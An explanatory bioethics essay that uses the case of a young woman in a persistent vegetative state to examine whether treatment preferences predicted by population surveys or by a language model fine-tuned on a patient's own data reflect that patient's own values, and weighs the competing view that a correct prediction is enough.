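# Whether values an AI predicts from a person's own data are that person's own

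## How a computer model predicts what a patient would have wanted

A patient preference predictor is a computer model that estimates which treatment a person would choose if illness or injury had not taken away their ability to decide. Almost all such models are still proposals. The older design, from 2007, infers a patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. A newer design would adapt a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to the patient's own messages, medical records and past choices. Its proposers expect the predictions to reflect the patient's own values, but critics doubt that a model fitted to someone's records can do that.

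*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newer design with a case. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest at home. She survives, but lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she has barely recovered, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. The doctors ask her family whether to keep giving her food and water through a tube or to stop and let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

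### Who decides for S, and by what standard

An advance directive might have settled the matter. In this document, people who can still make decisions state which treatments they would accept or refuse later, or name someone to decide for them. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea in the United States to 1967. By 1986, 41 states had laws on living wills, an early form of directive, but the instructions were often too vague or too specific to guide care. Only about 30% of American adults take part in this kind of planning, so S's lack of a directive is typical.

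When a patient cannot make a medical decision and has left no directive, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key decision was due. They explain that a surrogate should first follow any wish the patient stated. If there is none, the surrogate should work out what she would presumably have wanted from her values, her earlier life choices and her remarks on related subjects. Only without such evidence should the surrogate decide by her best interests, meaning whatever would benefit her most. Even then her preferences matter, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, because many people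 regard getting what one prefers as good evidence of well-being, or as part of it.

S's family has no stated wish to follow and has to work out a presumed one. It is trying to meet the standard of substituted judgment, under which a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper from September 2026, splits this standard into a counterfactual question and a normative claim. The question is what S would have decided had she been in these circumstances and able to decide. The claim is that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A computer model can help only with the question, because whether doctors ought to act on the answer is a moral matter that a forecast cannot settle.

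Surrogates often answer the question wrongly, and many find the task distressing. That is why researchers went looking for help from statistics.

### Choice, preference, value and reason

Suppose S had thought about feeding tubes some years before her collapse. If she had signed a form refusing one, that would have been a choice, meaning an act on a particular day by someone able to decide. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. S may have preferred dying to spending years on a tube without awareness, and never have signed anything or told anyone. A value is something a person treats as a reason for preferences across many situations. If S valued independence, this would affect more than her view of feeding tubes. It might also affect how she handled money or whether she would ever let a carer into her home. A reason is the particular consideration that counts for her in this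 case, for instance that she would depend on other people for everything while on the tube.

Another woman might rank the two options exactly as S does because she cannot bear the thought of her husband spending his life at a bedside. She would share S's preference, but her reason and the value behind it would be different. S might also choose against her own preference by signing whatever form her husband put in front of her.

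Some of the disagreement about predictors is about which of these things matters. Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, stress the difference between a choice and a preference. On their view, a signed directive is good evidence of what S wanted, but by signing it she would also have exercised her authority over her own treatment, whereas a prediction of her preference, however accurate, is not an act of hers.

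The proposers of the newer design accept that what a patient would choose may not fit her values. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse intravenous drugs. If S had been that patient, an accurate predictor would forecast that she would refuse, and following that forecast might defeat everything else she cared about. The proposers therefore want the predictor to identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper preferences and values, even where she would have decided otherwise. This departs from the counterfactual question of what S would have decided. It also makes the predictor harder to check, because a healthy volunteer can report her decisions on a questionnaire, but judging which of them fit her deeper values requires interpretation.

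Earp and colleagues argue that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why or why not. Similarly, S's husband could be right about her preference without knowing her reasons.

### Predicting from a population

Rid and Wendler (2014) worked out the older design in detail in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers call it the PPP or P3, but "population predictor" is a plainer name.

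Rid and Wendler's method begins with a survey of 110 to 130 questions, which they would give to a representative sample of adults in a region such as the United States. Up to 83 of the questions are about the respondent, including age, gender, education, income, health, social support and experience of hospitals. Eighteen of those cover attitudes and values, including religion, politics, attitudes to death and the activities the person most values. Six more are about general goals, such as prolonging life even at reduced quality. Respondents then consider 10 to 20 imagined medical situations and say, for each, whether they would want treatment and how strongly they feel about it. Each situation specifies how badly the patient's mind is impaired at the start, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition the patient might end up in, how likely each outcome is and how long it would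 last. There are millions of possible combinations, so the survey has to concentrate on situations that are frequent or especially difficult.

Statisticians then look for characteristics that go with particular answers and combine them in a model. Rid and Wendler leave the method open. One of the simplest candidates is logistic regression, which for a given medical situation estimates the probability *p* that a person wants treatment:

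log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a fact about the person, such as age or religiousness, expressed as a number. The starting level is *b*₀, and each other *b* is the weight of one of these facts. Other people's survey answers determine the starting level and all the weights.

To use the model, a clinician enters the new patient's characteristics and medical situation. Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering enough to reason, remember and communicate. The model estimates what someone like her would most likely want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a forerunner of this model and gives the example of a family being told that 90% of people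 like the patient want a breathing tube in this situation. Earp and colleagues suppose that the finding for S might be that most young women of similar age and background would not want tube feeding to continue.

The *x*'s in the population predictor could include S's religiousness or her attitude to death, so it is a little inaccurate to call it purely demographic, as later authors often do. But S cannot fill in the form, so her family would have to do it for her, and Rid and Wendler warn that relatives may project their own religious outlook onto the patient. The survey plan also includes no questions about *why* people want what they want, an idea Rid and Wendler raise in a note but don't develop. In another note they remark that owning a pet, or liking the colour yellow, might turn out to correlate strongly with wanting maximal treatment. Such a fact could improve the predictions, though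 hardly anyone would give it as a reason for staying on a feeding tube.

McElfresh and colleagues imagine a program that predicts whether a woman in a coma after a car accident would want life-sustaining treatment. When she set up her profile, she recorded that she was strongly religious. In the program's database, 97% of the other strongly religious patients want such treatment whatever the circumstances, and partly on that basis the program predicts with 94% confidence that she wants it too. The prediction combines a fact she recorded about herself with a link between religion and treatment preferences drawn from other patients.

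### Predicting from one person's records

Critics objected that facts about a group are the wrong basis for a decision about one patient, and Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor (P4) to meet them. It would adapt a language model to S alone, producing what they call a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could question about her treatment. They describe five versions, which developers could combine. The versions differ in the data that go in:

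| Source of data | What it would mean for S |
|---|---|
| The patient's own writing and traces of past behaviour | Emails, blog and social media posts, treatment decisions in her health records, transcripts of talks with her doctors |
| Direct questions about treatment | Her answers to questionnaires or interviews about imagined medical situations, perhaps at a routine check-up |
| Experiments that force trade-offs | Her choices in a series of dilemmas, perhaps as a game on a phone, which could bring out values she could not easily report |
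| People close to the patient | Answers from her husband and parents about what she would want, most likely given after her collapse |
| Any of these, with a different starting model | A model trained on population surveys, or on many people's health records and social media activity, in place of a general one |

S can no longer complete a questionnaire or play a game, so unless she did so earlier, developers would have only her writing, her records and her family's answers. Her relatives' answers would conflict, and the designers would set how much weight each relative's answers received. Her writing is her own, but at 26 she may never have written about feeding tubes. Earp and colleagues add that patients should be able to exclude material in advance, such as social media posts more than a decade old that no longer fit who they are.

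Fine-tuning is the technique that Earp and colleagues propose for turning such material into predictions. A language model starts out as a base model, trained on text by a great many people. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next:

P(next word | text so far; *w*)

*w* stands for the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output. Training repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the word that actually came next in the training text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller body of text, here S's. According to Earp and colleagues, this additional training affects the last few layers of the network, which are the final stages in calculating the output from the input. The model keeps its general language ability, but its output becomes more like S's text.

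The designers decide how many of the base model's layers to change and how many times to run the training through S's text (each run is an epoch). These decisions affect how strongly the result reflects S's text and how strongly it still reflects the base model, as Earp and colleagues acknowledged in their 2026 paper. For example, training on S's health records for more epochs than on her shopping history would make the health records count for more.

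Their early evidence that fine-tuning can capture an individual came from writing style. One model, fine-tuned on the publications of three of the proposers, seemed to reproduce their style and ways of arguing. Another, fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gave answers to new questions that convincingly resembled his own. Neither model had to predict a medical decision, and sounding like a person doesn't show that a model can rank treatments as that person would.

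Prompting leaves *w* unchanged and changes the "text so far" instead. Suppose S had given a long interview a year before her collapse. A developer could put the transcript in the model's input, add a description of her present condition and ask which treatment the speaker would want. The model would answer using the same weights it uses for every other user, and nothing of S would remain in it once the transcript was removed from the input. Her husband could compare the answer with what she said in the transcript, whereas fine-tuning would spread the influence of her text across the weights, where no relative could find it. The two techniques can be combined, and even a fine-tuned model needs a prompt that asks the question. The wording of that question can change the answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and hope to reduce it by testing.

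Earp and colleagues describe how researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind applied language models to two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to simulate each person's attitudes and behaviour. They suggest that a somewhat longer interview about medical preferences would give another version of the personalised predictor. As of April 2026, they had not completed a detailed prototype of their own. Starke and colleagues published a proof of concept for a similar tool in 2025, using other machine-learning methods.

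### What the model would report, and to whom

The personalised predictor would estimate which treatments S would want and how she would want the decision made, for example how large a part her husband or her parents should have in it. It would also estimate how certain she would be of these preferences and how strong they would be, so that her doctors could tell whether she cared more about the feeding tube or about leaving the decision to her family.

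How certain S was about her wishes differs from how confident the model is in its prediction. If S was torn about tube feeding, the best possible prediction would be a confident report that she was unsure. This is a difficulty for language models, because the confident tone of their answers doesn't show how well the evidence supports them. Earp and colleagues want this problem addressed before any clinical use.

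The proposers intend these predictions to support surrogates, though their position has changed over the years. Shalowitz and colleagues raised the more radical possibility of using the prediction in place of a surrogate. Rid and Wendler kept the final decision with surrogates. Their prediction could aid discussion or, as Funer and Hempeler explain, serve as a default of varying strength. The strongest default would be set aside only for compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. In 2024 Earp and colleagues left open whether the personalised predictor should "supplement or supplant" surrogates when the two conflict. Two years later they described it as a supplement, with relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision. S is a hard case for that position because her family has no single view to supplement. Any clear prediction would favour either her husband or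 her parents, and it might well settle the dispute whatever its official status.

Suppose a model adapted to S's emails and records predicts that she would want tube feeding to continue, although most women like her would not. Earp and colleagues use her case to illustrate this possibility, and they argue that such predictions would "more directly reflect each patient's own reasons and values". But the outputs they list are preferences, with estimates of how certain and how strong they are, rather than values. Any values involved must lie elsewhere, whether in what S wrote, in the model's weights or in how her family and doctors interpret the result. In what sense could those values belong to S?

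## The view that values drawn from a person's own data are the person's own

For Earp and colleagues, the values behind a prediction would be S's because the model would learn them from material that is hers. They want to use material "produced primarily by themselves", that is, by the patients, and they expect it to contain each patient's preferences, "if only implicitly". They don't set the argument out in steps, but its strongest form, applied to S, has three premises and a conclusion:

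1. S produced the material herself while she was competent, meaning able to make her own medical decisions.
2. The material encodes her preferences and values, if only implicitly.
3. A model adapted to the material extracts the structure of those preferences and applies it to a situation she never wrote about.
4. So the model's predictions reflect S's own reasons and values more directly than a prediction from her age, education and other group characteristics could.

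Suppose S's emails never mention feeding tubes, but they show her turning down a loan from her parents, leaving a well-paid job because her manager checked everything she did, and arguing with her sister about whether their grandmother should go into a care home. A friend who read them might conclude that S valued independence, and then work out what this implied about tube feeding. The third premise is that a language model can do something similar. The population predictor works best for the situations its survey covered. Earp and colleagues expect a language model to find a more general pattern, because it draws on all the feelings and reasons that S expressed in her writing.

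Their evidence for this premise comes from outside medicine. Language models have predicted people's film ratings, and their answers to one survey from their answers to others, often using few examples. Earp and colleagues admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death, and call the extension to medicine a key assumption that researchers still have to test.

The conclusion is also only comparative, so a prediction could reflect S's values more directly than her age does and still reflect them badly. A year later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious claim in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. They wrote that the predictor could connect more accurately to a patient's "authentic prior values" than surrogates now do, since it "draws directly from the patient's own recorded expressions and behaviours".

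### Why its holders think it answers the critics

The argument is a reply to critics of the population predictor, including the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin. They held that an accurate guess about S is not enough to respect her autonomy, her right to run her own life. On a strong version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to John, a decision for S should be based only on reasons, values and evidence that she considered herself, or would have considered. S is unlikely to have reasoned that she should refuse tube feeding because most women of 26 refuse it, but her emails contain considerations that she raised herself.

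Collin O'Neil proposed a milder test, under which a prediction must use information that S would see as suitably related to how her preferences formed, or at least would not reject. The personalised predictor seems to do better on this test too, but S could reject even data that she produced herself. Jakob Mainz pointed out that many people have strong preferences about how others work out their wishes, and S might not have wanted anyone to infer hers from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they would let people exclude sources or refuse the predictor altogether.

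The new design could also make correct predictions for people who are unlike their group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the women who match S on every survey characteristic would refuse tube feeding. A population predictor gives all these women the same answer, so it is wrong about one in five of them. If S is among the other 20%, her form can't reveal it. A longer form would make the group smaller, but the same problem would arise within it. Her emails might reveal it, for instance if she had written that her uncle's doctors gave up on him too soon. Earp and colleagues conclude that, given enough material about S, the prediction can be valid for her even if she is nothing like other people of her background.

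This is the most persuasive part of their case, though "not at all similar" goes too far. Unless S herself connected her remark about her uncle with a decision about her own feeding tube, the model will make that connection using patterns it learned from other people's text.

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, also object that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which takes a rich experience of her and her life story. A prediction made without that understanding might be right only by chance. Earp and colleagues see a double standard in this objection. They argue that if S's husband had recently discussed her wishes with her and reported them correctly, nobody would accuse him of disrespect for not fully grasping her reasons. In their 2026 paper, they add that a language model can at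 least offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state.

Both examples support the view because the patient had already made up his or her mind. The husband passes on what S told him, and the man who wrote the email had considered a case very like his own. S reached no view about feeding tubes in her emails about the loan and the job, so the model would have to produce one for her. The comparison with the husband gives little support to such a prediction.

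### Four senses of "own"

Suppose the model predicts that S would refuse tube feeding, and the prediction depends on her valuing independence above length of life. Someone who calls this value her own could mean at least four things.

| Sense of "own" | What it requires |
|---|---|
| About S | The claim describes S, whether or not it is true of her |
| Caused by S's conduct | The model arrived at the value because of what S wrote or did |
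| Held by S | S really did put independence above length of life when she formed preferences, whether or not she noticed |
| Endorsed by S | S accepted this value, on reflection, as one to act on |

A value can be S's own in one of these senses without being hers in the others. A stranger might correctly guess that she valued independence, although her conduct played no part in the guess. Her habit of quoting song lyrics about freedom could lead a model to ascribe to her a value she never held. She could also hold a value without endorsing it, as she would if she treated her parents' approval as a reason in almost everything she did but wished she could stop. Philosophers disagree about whether approval would then be one of her values in the sense that should guide her doctors.

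The first premise is that S produced the material while competent. This supports the claim that the value is about her and that her conduct caused the model to find it. Her competence adds a little more support, since she wrote the emails when she could run her own life. But a competent person can write an email as a joke or in anger, without reflecting on what she values.

The premise is also false of some of the data that Earp and colleagues would feed into the model. Their fine-tuning text may be "written by or describing an individual". S's health records would describe her decisions in her doctors' words. In the version built on relatives' answers, her husband and parents would produce the material. They formed their beliefs about S by living with her, so her conduct would still be an indirect cause of their answers, but their own hopes and values would shape those answers too. In the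 version whose starting model is trained on population data, S's emails would still be hers, but the predictor would also be built from other people's answers or records. This would make the conclusion's contrast with the population predictor much less sharp.

The second premise moves from what S produced to what she held. The word "encodes" makes this step look smaller than it is. A footprint in mud encodes the walker's weight, in that someone could work out the weight from it, but the walker expressed nothing by leaving it. Some of S's data could be like this. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) separates information that is merely about a patient from evidence that directly captures the beliefs, values and commitments she expressed. Marchegiani imagines a base model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life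 support after severe brain damage. Given a patient's takeaway orders and viewing history, the model might correctly predict that she would refuse.

That patient's data would be her own, and her conduct would have caused the prediction, but her values would have played no part in it. Marchegiani concludes that the predictor would be doing what the population predictor does. The example is plausible, because Earp and colleagues list purchasing and browsing histories among the possible materials. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a 2024 editorial in Bioethics Today, questioned what it would mean to verify that such sources predict preferences. Even where S was plainly expressing something, what she wrote may distort what she valued, for example if she was writing to please her parents.

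Suppose, though, that S's emails do contain her values. The third premise then requires the model to identify the right ones, but different values may fit the same emails. S may have left her job because she valued independence, or because she couldn't bear that particular manager. The model also has to give the value the right weight in a new situation, since someone who put independence ahead of money might not put it ahead of staying alive. If the model does both, the value is one that S held, but the fact that the emails were hers doesn't show that the model succeeded.

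None of the premises is about endorsement, though holders of the view often write as if they had established it. In 2024 they described the surrogate's aim as choosing what the patient "would endorse if currently autonomous". In 2025 Earp and colleagues wrote of a person's "competently held/endorsed values and preferences", which treats holding a value and endorsing it as the same thing, although they differ in the case of parental approval. In the same paper they describe the model's material as "produced by, or otherwise pertaining to" the patient, which treats data that S created and data that merely concern her as equally good.

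The argument is strongest when the data include the person's own statements about what she values. If S had answered a questionnaire about tube feeding and explained her answer, she would very likely have been stating a value she endorsed. The argument is much weaker for the emails about her manager, because someone else has to infer from them what she valued, and nobody asked her whether she accepted that value.

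Some critics, including Funer and Hempeler, ask for more than endorsement, because a prediction is not something the patient does. Marchegiani quotes the philosopher Marco Annoni, to whom Earp and colleagues were replying in 2025, as holding that a patient must have expressed the preference "through some specific act of self-determination". Annoni also argued that the looser standard would permit too much. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo because the patient would probably prefer it.

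Earp and colleagues reply that a competent patient's current choice comes first, and that deceiving him undermines it. S has no current choice, so a prediction can't undermine one. In their view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and following values inferred from S's past respects her more than relying on other people's opinions about her best interests. They add that medicine already accepts practices that fall short of specific, first-person consent, such as broad consent to research on stored tissue samples.

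The reply deals with the placebo case. It also makes the view more modest. If respect comes in degrees, a value inferred from S's emails could be worth following without being fully hers, and this is easier to defend than the claim that the value is her own.

### The biographer and the letters

A biographer reads forty years of a dead novelist's letters. The novelist refused two literary prizes and told everyone that she didn't care about her reputation. But the letters show that after each refusal she asked her friends what the newspapers had written about it, and that she dropped one friend for praising a rival. The biographer concludes that recognition mattered to her more than anything else, though she would have denied it.

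A value that a biographer finds in a woman's letters is not hers just because it was found there. If the biographer had misread her, the claim would still be about her and would still have come from letters she wrote.

Suppose a second biographer reads the same letters and decides that what mattered most to the novelist was loyalty. On this reading, she refused the prizes because the judges had passed over her friends, asked for news because she wanted those friends to write back, and dropped the one who had praised her rival because she felt betrayed. Both biographers worked only from her letters. If that were enough to make a value hers, recognition and loyalty would each have mattered to her more than anything else, which is impossible. So a value doesn't become hers because someone inferred it from her letters, though the letters can be evidence of what she valued.

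A defender's best reply is to accept this and deny that it harms the view. The novelist's denial doesn't settle what she valued, because people can be wrong about themselves. Earp and colleagues mention that many patients struggle to explain their preferences when clinicians ask, and one version of their predictor uses forced trade-offs to reach values that people can't consciously access. Forty years of letters may be better evidence than what the novelist liked to tell people, and they are certainly better evidence than her age and profession, which might be all that a population predictor has. If two biographers disagree, they can go back to the letters and argue about who has read them better.

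This seems right as a defence of the claim that the novelist *held* the value. Her denial is only one piece of evidence about that, but it is very strong evidence that she didn't endorse the value. A defender who overrules it therefore has to give up the claim that the biographer found a value she endorsed. If she were still alive, the biographer could show her the letters, and she might admit that recognition had mattered to her after all. Earp and colleagues hope that AI could help people in this way, by making their implicit values explicit and sometimes challenging them. But she would only be admitting that she held the value, and she might still be ashamed of it and refuse to let it guide her. To endorse it, she would have to make a further decision, which S can no longer do.

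The reply also changes what the argument depends on. Recognition now counts as the novelist's value because the biographer was right about her, and the letters matter because they made him more likely to be right. Someone who guessed the same thing from her date of birth and profession, without reading the letters, would also have been right.

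## The view that a correct prediction is enough, whatever it is drawn from

Some writers think a correct prediction is enough, because respecting a patient who can no longer decide means choosing what she would have chosen. On this view, the source of a prediction matters only as evidence, since some sources are more likely to give the right answer. A prediction that a patient would refuse tube feeding may be just as correct if it is drawn from her date of birth as if it is drawn from her emails. Earp and colleagues describe this as the standard of getting the right answer, regardless of how anyone got it.

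The main defence of this view came in 2022 from the bioethicists E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler. They were defending the population predictor, which Wendler had helped to design, but they thought most of their arguments applied to other designs too. They imagine a game show in which your spouse has to guess which treatment you would want in a series of medical situations. You win a million dollars if every guess is right, and nothing otherwise. They assume that nearly everyone would want their spouse to use whatever method works best, even if it relied on facts they would never treat as reasons in their own choices. They think many patients feel the same way about real treatment.

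The example is a good one, but its contestant already has an answer to each question, and the host can check it. S may never have formed a preference about feeding tubes, in which case a prediction could only be right about what she would have decided if asked.

Matching the decision the patient would have made is only one way to define the right answer. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, worry that substituted judgment has become a "blunt instrument" when it should sometimes help people explore who the patient was. Phillips and Wendler (2015), in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, saw practical and theoretical problems in requiring surrogates to always make the decision the patient would have made. A defender could therefore count a prediction as right if it picks the treatment that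 best fits the patient's values. On either definition, what a prediction is drawn from does not affect whether it is right.

### The blue buses

Many people who like the game show example become uneasy when the only evidence is a statistic about a group. Lawyers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence. Sharadin (2018) explains it with a standard example in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. A blue bus hits a woman's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company.

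In an American civil case, the woman only has to show that her claim is more likely true than false. Even allowing for the witness, the bus very probably belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Yet most American courts would not find against the company on this evidence, and according to Sharadin, most legal scholars think it would still fall short if the company ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses. They want evidence about this particular accident, such as a second witness who saw the Blue Bus Company's name.

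Sharadin then imagines a hospital practice that nobody has proposed. In an advance directive, you refused extensive palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms, for exactly the circumstances you are now in. The hospital's ethics board finds that people with your demographic characteristics have a 99.94% chance of wanting such care. It concludes that you really want it too, whatever you wrote, and the doctors provide it.

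You seem to have a serious complaint, but you can't simply complain that the doctors are probably giving you the wrong treatment. People sometimes make mistakes about their own preferences. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that directives state people's real preferences correctly 99% of the time. Then, among a million people like you:

| | Want palliative care | Do not want it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 999,400 | 600 |
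| Of these, refuse it in a directive | 9,994 (1%, by mistake) | 594 (99%, correctly) |

Of the 10,588 people who refuse the care in writing, about 94% want it. So the board is probably right about you, even though your directive is very good evidence of what you want. Sharadin also rules out the complaint that the board ignored your directive, by stipulating that you wrote it only to get the treatment you preferred and didn't care about having it followed for its own sake.

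If a correct prediction were enough in every case, the board would have done nothing wrong. Defenders can avoid this result by applying the view only to patients who have not decided for themselves. Jardas and colleagues have such patients in mind, since they want a predictor for cases in which nobody knows what the patient would have chosen. The limit is sensible, but defenders who adopt it accept that a person's own decision can have an authority that doesn't come from its accuracy. They must still show whether anything besides accuracy matters for S, who made no decision.

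### Why the statistic seems to be the wrong kind of ground

Sharadin considers two explanations of the unease. The first, which he calls the autonomy diagnosis, is that predicting a person's preferences from her group membership treats those preferences as if her group had determined them. A man who refuses palliative care would not say he does so because he is white, unmarried and in his thirties. He has formed his preference for reasons and could revise it, which the statistic leaves out.

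The second explanation is a debunking one, which accounts for the unease without treating it as a sign of any real wrong. Sharadin imagines a guest who has learned that listeners to National Public Radio (NPR), an American network, tend to prefer wine to ale, and who therefore takes wine to a host who listens to it. He need not think that she likes wine *because* she listens to the radio. Even if the two are causally linked, her taste is still her own, since causes outside our control influence nearly everything we choose. She might take offence if he said only "I know you listen to NPR", because it would sound as if he thought her listening habits had produced her taste. But if he explained that he wanted to bring something she would like and had used the correlation as a guide, it would be unreasonable of her to stay offended.

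Sharadin is tempted by the debunking explanation and doubts that anyone can make the autonomy diagnosis work, although he is often cited, including by Jardas and colleagues, as a critic of the population predictor. He concludes only that if naked statistics are a serious problem in court, they should worry us at the bedside too.

Jardas and colleagues agree that predicting a preference is different from claiming what caused it. An American's region of birth might help to predict whether he wants aggressive treatment at the end of life, perhaps because people in some regions are more reluctant to burden others. Someone can make this prediction without believing that being born there caused his preference, let alone that it left him no choice.

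Jardas and colleagues also resist the comparison with the courts. A court has to overcome a presumption that the company is not liable. Doctors deciding whether to put a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia on a ventilator may have no such presumption, since it may be unclear both what is medically best and what he would have wanted. Fifty years ago doctors would have assumed that they should prolong his life, but after the Quinlan case and others on the right to refuse treatment, American doctors no longer always assume this. They add that a prediction would be most naked for patients who left no evidence of their wishes and have no relatives or friends, the same patients for whom it would be most useful.

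This last point is persuasive, because a statistic about similar people is better than nothing. The point about presumptions is less convincing in S's case. Stopping her tube feeding would end her life, so someone could reasonably accept a statistic as grounds for continuing it and still want evidence about S herself before stopping it.

Another explanation of the courts' reluctance is that the statistics would have been the same whatever had happened, and this seems to favour personal data. The Blue Bus Company would run 99% of the blue buses whichever bus had hit the car, whereas a witness would probably have said something different if the other company's bus had done it. Similarly, S would be 26 whether or not she wanted tube feeding, but her emails might have been different if she had wanted something else. A defender of the correct-answer view can accept all this, because evidence that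 varies with what the patient wanted will often make the prediction more likely to be right. If it doesn't, the defender sees no other reason to prefer it.

### Evidence that the patient would not have used

Stephen John's objection concerns the categories used in a prediction. He agrees with Sharadin that using a correlation doesn't imply causation, but suspects that relatives in a life-or-death situation would be harder to reassure than a dinner host.

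In a 2018 reply to Sharadin, John describes Jane, whose upbringing in a churchgoing family shaped many of her preferences, including some about life and death. She has since thought about her religion and concluded that it is true, and in John's view this makes the preferences her own. An algorithm now uses her religious upbringing to predict what she would want in a complicated medical case she has never considered. John sees no disrespect in this, because the prediction fits how Jane understands herself. She might happily have used the algorithm to find out what she thought.

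Suppose the algorithm can predict the same preference, just as accurately, from Jane's age, though she never thinks of herself or her actions in terms of her age. John holds that using this prediction would fail to respect her autonomy, even though she would get the same treatment. He thinks people may prefer a sister or husband to decide for them, even one more likely to be wrong, because a relative at least tries to reason in terms the patient would use. Similarly, John might prefer that his son choose his birthday present by trying to think as John does, even if Amazon would make a better choice.

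John still counts getting the right treatment as one important part of respecting a patient, and he allows that this may sometimes be a good reason to use a predictor whose categories she would not endorse. Earp and colleagues attribute a stricter claim to his 2014 paper, that decisions should rest only on considerations the patient took or would have taken into account. That claim leaves no room for this trade-off, and it would also exclude some good personal evidence. Suppose S's husband had noticed that she refused almost every new thing at first and agreed to it a week later. She might never have noticed this herself, but it would be odd to forbid him to consider it.

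Jardas and colleagues reply that John has confused evidence with reasons. When a predictor uses a patient's birthplace, the birthplace serves as evidence of what the patient would want, not as a reason to withhold treatment. John could answer that surrogates should also avoid evidence that the patient would not endorse, so Jardas and colleagues ask why a surrogate's method should matter to the patient's autonomy at all.

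Jardas and colleagues start from the fact that S can no longer make decisions. Nobody can respect her autonomy by leaving the decision to her, but other people can still keep the course of her life in line with her preferences and values. To explain what belongs to the course of a life, they borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. If a friend of his then helped her, this might be kind, but it would not respect Parfit's autonomy. Her success would become part of his life only if he worked for it or if it affected him. Jardas and colleagues apply the same test to treatment. A feeding tube happens to S, but her husband's reasons for choosing it are neither something she does nor something that happens to her, so in their view these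 reasons have no bearing on her autonomy.

Jardas and colleagues test this view on a hard case. Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident, and her surrogate, Suarez, has to choose between giving her intensive care and giving her supportive care until she dies. He knows that she was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching the treatment she would want if he enters her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out. Jardas and colleagues say that Suarez should enter it if he cares only about her autonomy. Her wish to keep it out still counts, but as a separate consideration he has to weigh against her autonomy.

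This argument seems too quick. By their own test, something can become part of a person's life because she acts to bring it about. If Tilquin told Suarez to ignore her birthplace, she acted, and his using it would defeat what she tried to do. Their argument works better for a patient like S, who never gave anyone instructions about predictors. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) based a new objection on wishes like Tilquin's, though he found Jardas and colleagues convincing on the older objections.

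### O'Neil's condition

Collin O'Neil's position lies between John's strict claim and the view that any accurate source will do. O'Neil doesn't require the patient to regard the information behind a prediction as a reason, as long as she would accept, or at least not reject, its link with how her preferences formed.

O'Neil's condition and John's strict claim give different results for someone who has left the church she grew up in. She would no longer consider its teaching in a medical decision, so the strict claim would exclude her upbringing. But she might readily admit that her upbringing had shaped her attitude to suffering, and O'Neil's condition would then let a predictor use it. She might reject a prediction based on her liking for the colour yellow, however well it worked, and the condition would then exclude it. The condition would also exclude S's purchases, although they were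 hers, if she had thought it absurd to connect her shopping with her death.

The condition captures something many people feel, but it is hard to apply. S can't tell anyone what she would reject, so somebody would have to predict that too. What she would reject may also depend on how much she knows. She might dismiss her region of birth as irrelevant if someone only mentioned it, but change her mind on learning that it raised the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%. If informed reactions are the ones that count, O'Neil's condition will permit almost anything that improves accuracy when patients care mostly about getting the right treatment. It would still protect someone who objected while fully aware that leaving the information out would make the prediction less accurate.

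### Whether a model has to grasp the patient's reasons

The objections so far concern what goes into the prediction. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox object to using a language model to produce it. Their title refers to the comparison of language models with parrots, which can produce words without regard to their meaning. They point out that a model may favour or oppose prolonging life depending on how someone phrases the question. Nobody would rely on a relative whose answers changed in this way. A defender of the correct-answer view can agree, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

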